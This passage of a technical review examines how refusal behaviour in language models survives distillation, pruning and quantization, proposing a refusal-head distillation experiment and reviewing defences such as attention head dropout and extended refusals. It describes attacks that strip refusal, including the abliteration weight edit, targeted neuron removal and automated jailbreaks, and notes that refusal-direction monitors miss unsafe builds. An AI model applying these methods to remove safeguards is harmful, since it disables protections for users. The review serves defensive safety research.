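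This is the only one of the six methods shown to work across model families, and it does so by matching outputs alone. It transfers from small models to large ones, whereas compression requires the reverse.

### How refusal heads could be distilled

This reference proposes an experiment, built from published parts, that nobody has tested. It could distill Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, using the instruction-tuned version of each. Budathoki and colleagues found that ordinary distillation on harmless data in the chat template more than tripled this student's attack success rate on HarmBench. The experiment would test whether matching refusal heads prevents more of that increase than matching outputs does.

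To choose the heads, researchers would copy each teacher head's output from a harmful prompt into a similar harmless one and record how much the log-odds of refusal rise. They would keep heads with a consistent effect across several sets of prompts. They would then replace the whole group's outputs on harmful prompts with values from harmless ones. If the teacher still refuses as strongly as before, the group isn't a good target and the experiment should stop.

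Circuit Distillation pairs teacher heads with student heads by how much performance falls when each is removed. This works poorly if removing one head barely changes refusal. In the tests on Llama-2, silencing a few fixed heads had little effect on refusal. Suppose a model refuses 196 of 200 harmful requests, and removing any single head leaves between 195 and 197 refusals. One or two replies would then determine every pairing, so the matches would be close to random, and random pairs did harm in the Circuit Distillation experiments.

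Log-odds would give a finer measure than counting refusals, but later components may still compensate for a missing head. An alternative that avoids removal is to compare what each head writes along its own model's refusal direction. For head i and prompt x, the contribution is

c_i(x) = r̂ · O_i(x) / G

O_i(x) is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the last token. G is the gap between the model's average projections onto r̂ for harmful and harmless prompts, measured before training. The result is a single number regardless of the model's width, and dividing by G puts the two models on a common scale.

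Suppose a teacher head writes an average of 2.0 along r̂ on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones, and the whole model's gap between the two kinds of prompt is 10. The head supplies (2.0 − 0.5)/10, or 15%, of that gap. In a student with a gap of 6, head A writes 0.9 and 0.3, which is 10% of the gap, and head B writes −0.6 and 0.3, which is −15%. Head A is the better match. If the score ignored sign, head B would appear to match the teacher head exactly, even though it works against refusal.

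Many heads will have similar averages, so the match should also compare how their contributions vary across different kinds of harmful prompts. Even then, the method will miss early heads that affect refusal only through later components, as RDSHA does.

**Adding the loss.** Once each teacher head i has a student partner j, the training loss could be

L = L_KD + λ · Σ (c_j(x) − c_i(x))², summed over the matched pairs

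L_KD is the usual KL divergence between the teacher's and student's outputs. Both terms should cover harmful and harmless prompts, so that the student doesn't learn to write the refusal signal on every prompt. Unlike CKA, the added term depends on the sign and strength of a head's contribution.

Ordinary distillation in the chat template moved this student's refusal direction, so a fixed r̂ could become outdated. Researchers could recompute r̂ at intervals, as Ham and colleagues do for their teacher, and check each time that removing it still reduces refusal.

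**Testing the result.** The test requests should come from different collections and include kinds of harm that were absent from training. A judge should assess the content of the replies. The experiment would need at least these controls:

- Output-only distillation on the same prompts. Simply including harmful prompts may provide most of the benefit, and ROPD shows how well output matching can work.
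- Random pairs of heads from the same layers. Because random matching can do harm, the matched heads would have to beat output-only distillation as well.
- The same matched heads with a random direction in place of r̂.
- Amplifying everything a layer writes along the refusal direction, as AIRD does. If this works equally well, there is little reason to match individual heads.
- Over-refusal tests on XSTest's safe prompts and on harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

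The test set would also have to be large. If the samples are independent, distinguishing an ASR of 12% from one of 8% with the usual 80% power takes about 880 requests per model, almost nine times as many as JailbreakBench contains. Comparing the models' replies to the same requests would reduce that number, but the researchers would still need to train several students from different random seeds.

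Finally, they would repeat the copying test on the student's matched heads, using new prompts. If those heads now affect refusal more than they do after output-only distillation, the student has probably acquired part of the teacher's mechanism. If ASR falls but the heads' effects don't change, the extra loss has probably made the student safer in some other way.

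## Should a student copy the teacher's refusal mechanism at all?

Training a student to match a teacher's refusal heads makes sense only if the teacher's refusal mechanism is worth copying. That is plausible but mostly untested, and researchers who defend models against attacks often try instead to break up the mechanism that ordinary refusal training produces.

### The case for copying

One argument for copying the mechanism is that developers can check a mechanism they already understand. If a student refuses through known counterparts of the teacher's heads or direction, its developer can measure those components in every compressed build and repair them if they weaken. Measuring them would take less work than judging thousands of replies, and it might reveal problems with requests missing from the test set.

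Such checks have performed poorly on models compressed or distilled without any matching. The refusal direction had barely changed in Kadadekar's unsafe builds and in the plain-text Llama student that Budathoki and colleagues found gave more harmful replies on HarmBench. An unchanged direction is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a change is still a reason to investigate.

A copied mechanism may also generalize better than imitated phrases. A student that imitates phrases might learn to write "I cannot" only after prompts like those in its training data, whereas one that had acquired the teacher's way of detecting harm should also refuse unfamiliar harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma became less safe after training on a safer model's replies, which shows that imitation can generalize badly. Nobody seems to have compared a student trained on replies with one trained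 to match refusal components. The closest evidence is Circuit Distillation's modest gain on entity tracking.

### Why concentrated refusal is easy to lose

A faithful copy would also inherit the mechanism's weak points. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, repeatedly found and removed the MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that contributed most to refusal. Removing 183 of roughly 530,000 neurons was enough to reach their threshold for degraded refusal. A smaller student could be even more fragile if it relies more heavily on each component, as Haskins and Adams's students did.

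Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this concentration to the repetitive openings of refusals in training data. If a refusal should start with token r, the gradient of the loss at the last layer is

g = −w_r + Σ p_k w_k

where w_k is the vector the model uses to score token k, and p_k is the probability it gives that token. Training moves activations against the gradient, and therefore towards w_r. If every refusal starts with "I", training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts towards the same vector.

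Labunets measures concentration with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a set of vectors varies substantially. For the target tokens, it equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening. If 80% start with "I", the stable rank is 1.25, and if five openings are equally common, it is 5. In OLMo-2 1B, when the openings were more varied, the activations had higher stable ranks and removing the refusal direction had less effect.

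The evidence comes from one small model, but it suggests a problem for distillation. Zhang and colleagues lowered the rate of unsafe replies in their student models by keeping only the teacher's simple refusals. However, such uniform data might also make refusal easier to remove.

### Training more heads to refuse

Huang and colleagues developed attention head dropout (AHD) as a defence against jailbreaks. They fine-tune a chat model on its own replies to 256 harmful instructions and to harmless Alpaca instructions. On the harmful ones, they switch off each head with a probability of 0.5 and double the outputs of the rest. The loss is

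L = 0.2 · L_harmful (with dropout) + 0.8 · L_harmless (without dropout)

Because different heads are missing each time, the model can't rely on a fixed few to refuse. After this training, harmful replies increased much more gradually as the researchers removed the heads that RDSHA ranked highest.

The table gives the share of harmful replies under two automated jailbreaks. AutoDAN-HGA evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and SI-GCG optimizes a suffix. The last column gives refusals on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse. Each cell shows the percentage before and after AHD.

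| Model | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 79.1 → 81.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 62.6 → 60.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 54.3 → 54.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 14.5 → 13.3 |

Over-refusal barely changed, and the largest loss on seven tests of general ability was 2.5 points. Huang and colleagues warn that dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.3 can cause overfitting and a notable loss of ability. The comparison is with the original models, so it doesn't separate the effect of dropout from the effect of extra training on refusals.

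Xie and colleagues include that control for a similar defence in the MLP blocks. They disable the 8,000 neurons that matter most for refusal, randomly drop 15% of the others, and train the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They then restore all the neurons and attack the model by removing the 3,700 that now matter most for refusal. Under this attack, the original Qwen2.5-7B complied with 279 of 313 harmful requests, and the defended model with 9. Plain fine-tuning, or training with only the disabling or only the random dropping, reduced the number to between 21 and 38. So most of the gain came from the additional training, and a smaller part came from forcing the model to use other neurons.

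Over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 4.0% to 4.8% when the training disabled 8,000 neurons. When it disabled only 1,000, the attack produced no harmful replies, but the model answered just 32.5% of harmless requests.

### Training longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed what the model says when it refuses. Abliteration is the permanent form of directional ablation. An attacker edits the weights so that no component can write along the refusal direction:

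W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

As a defence, the team had GPT-4o write extended refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, refuses explicitly, and then explains the ethical reasons. They fine-tuned three chat models on these replies and 5,711 harmless examples. For every model, they computed new candidate directions and removed the one whose removal prevented the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. All figures in the table are percentages. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

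| Model | Refused, intact | Refused, direction removed | Coherent, direction removed | MMLU, intact | MMLU, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100 | 20.7 | 100 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, extended refusals | 100 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended refusals | 100 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
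| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 100 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

Before any attack, the defence lowered the MMLU score by about one point and made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Abu Shairah and colleagues also note that users may dislike the longer replies and that other jailbreaks may still work. They didn't report over-refusal.

They conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions, but there are other possible explanations. The ordinary models had no extra training, so a fair control would be trained on short refusals to the same prompts. Extended replies also start with an overview, so whether the model refuses may not be determined until partway through the reply. A direction taken from the end of the prompt could miss this even if a single direction still controlled refusal. Computing the direction at the end of the overview would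 test this second explanation.

The scoring may also favor the defence. The judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview followed by ethical advice could count as a refusal even if the explicit refusal had disappeared. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, gave similar rates of 89.3% to 94.6%, but it also measures safety rather than refusal.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a more direct defence, which removes the refusal direction at random during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. Removing one fixed direction worked better than using a separate direction for each layer or recomputing the direction during training.

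### Copying the boundary

A different objection is that neither the mechanism nor the wording is the right thing to preserve. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that a student should preserve the boundary between proper refusal and over-refusal. This is a position paper with no new experiment on refusal. Its main point is that a similar overall score doesn't show that two models behave alike on the inputs that matter. Wang defines the loss of a particular capability as

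Δ = average of d(teacher's behavior on x, student's behavior on x)

where the prompts x come from a set chosen to test that capability and d measures disagreement. Suppose a set contains two harmful and two harmless borderline requests. The teacher refuses both harmful ones, while the student refuses one harmful and one harmless. Both have a refusal rate of 50%, but they disagree on two of the four requests, so Δ is 0.5.

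Wang recommends testing refusal on unsafe requests near the boundary, harmless requests that look suspicious, and jailbreaks in several languages. Authors would report the results in a "Distillation Loss Statement", along with any losses they accept and any intended differences from the teacher.

A student should differ from its teacher in some ways, because teachers make mistakes too. The original Llama-2 refused 79% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, and a student that copied its refusal boundary exactly would refuse them too. Dhoka and colleagues saw over-caution return when they retrained pruned models on the original models' replies. König and colleagues found that students can also inherit weakened refusal. But students don't always copy their teacher's mistakes. The teacher that Li and colleagues steered refused nearly every harmless instruction, while its students refused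 few.

A student that only imitates the teacher's refusal phrases may not learn which requests to refuse. An exact copy of the whole mechanism would include the boundary between requests the teacher refuses and requests it answers, but a partial copy may not. Suppose a teacher refuses when its refusal signal exceeds 8, and a borderline request produces 9. A student with matching heads, the same threshold and 80% of the signal strength would reach only 7.2 and comply. A student could also place the boundary correctly with an entirely different mechanism. Correcting the teacher's mistakes requires labels from another source, whichever components the student uses.

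### Can spread-out refusal still be monitored?

Monitoring and robustness partly conflict, because a component is most informative to monitor when refusal depends on it, which is also when losing it does the most damage.

However, spreading refusal over more neurons doesn't necessarily spread it over more directions, because thousands of neurons can write to the same direction. After Xie and colleagues' training, removing the refusal direction still made Qwen2.5-7B comply with 289 of 313 harmful requests, compared with 299 before the training. In Llama-3.2-3B, the number fell from 133 to 17. The trained Qwen model resisted the loss of neurons, but its refusals still depended on one direction that someone could monitor or attack. In the trained Llama model, most refusals no longer depended on that direction, so monitoring it would reveal less.

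A monitor could instead use all the activations. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the refusal direction reduced that distance by 38% in the ordinary Qwen2.5 1.5B but by only 13% in the version trained on extended refusals, so the two kinds of prompt remained easy to tell apart.

Still, the distance isn't a good measure of refusal. With the refusal direction removed, it was 83.3 in the ordinary Llama-2, which refused 20.7% of harmful requests, and 61.0 in the extended-refusal version, which refused 92.7%. Training may have changed the scale of the activations, but a developer who compared only these distances would wrongly pick the ordinary model as safer.

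*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) proposes a defence that edits specific layers, matrices or neurons after training, and argues that targeted edits are easier to interpret. However, knowing where the edits are does not show whether the model refuses. Checks on the refusal direction already miss unsafe builds of ordinary models, so spreading refusal out would probably lose little of the monitoring that works today.

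### Does it survive compression better?

No one has published a measurement of whether models trained with AHD or extended refusals keep more of their refusals after ordinary pruning, quantization or distillation. Xie and colleagues report a test called WANDA, but it removes the 3,700 highest-scoring neurons, whereas Wanda pruning normally removes the lowest-scoring weights.

Spreading the refusal signal over more heads makes the amount left after pruning more predictable, which helps only if the average amount left is enough for refusal. Suppose the signal totals 10, and pruning removes each contributing head with probability one half. If two heads supply 5 each and refusal needs a signal of at least 4, the model refuses 75% of the time. If 100 heads supply 0.1 each, it refuses about 98% of the time. But if refusal needs at least 6, those rates fall to 25% and about 3%. Pruning methods that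 remove small contributions might also remove many of the 100 heads. AHD may not prepare a model for this loss either, because it doubles the surviving heads' outputs during training, which keeps the average signal constant.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing test in *Aligned but Fragile*. They gave Llama-3 8B Instruct 100 steps of further safety training, then a refinement stage meant to make refusal withstand small changes to the weights. Each refinement step measures the loss once with random noise added to the weights and once with the same noise subtracted, then moves the weights towards the side with the lower loss. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench in percent.

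| Version | Unquantized | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| After safety training | 6.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 |
| After refinement of selected layers | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 |

With 4-bit weights, quantization raised the attack success rate by 10.3 percentage points in the original model and by 2.3 points after safety training. Refinement added little on this benchmark, lowering the rate from 14.7% to 12.3%. The percentages are consistent with 300 prompts, in which case that drop is seven replies. Refining all the layers, instead of only those most sensitive to noise and rounding, gave attack success rates of 6.7% with 4-bit weights and 14.0% with 4-bit weights and activations.

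Extra safety training can therefore help refusal survive quantization, at least in this model. Liu and colleagues didn't try to spread refusal over heads or directions. They also didn't measure over-refusal, so the trained model may simply refuse more of everything. A direct test of whether spreading helps would compress three versions of one model in the same way: the original, one trained with AHD or extended refusals, and one fine-tuned on short refusals to the same prompts without dropout.
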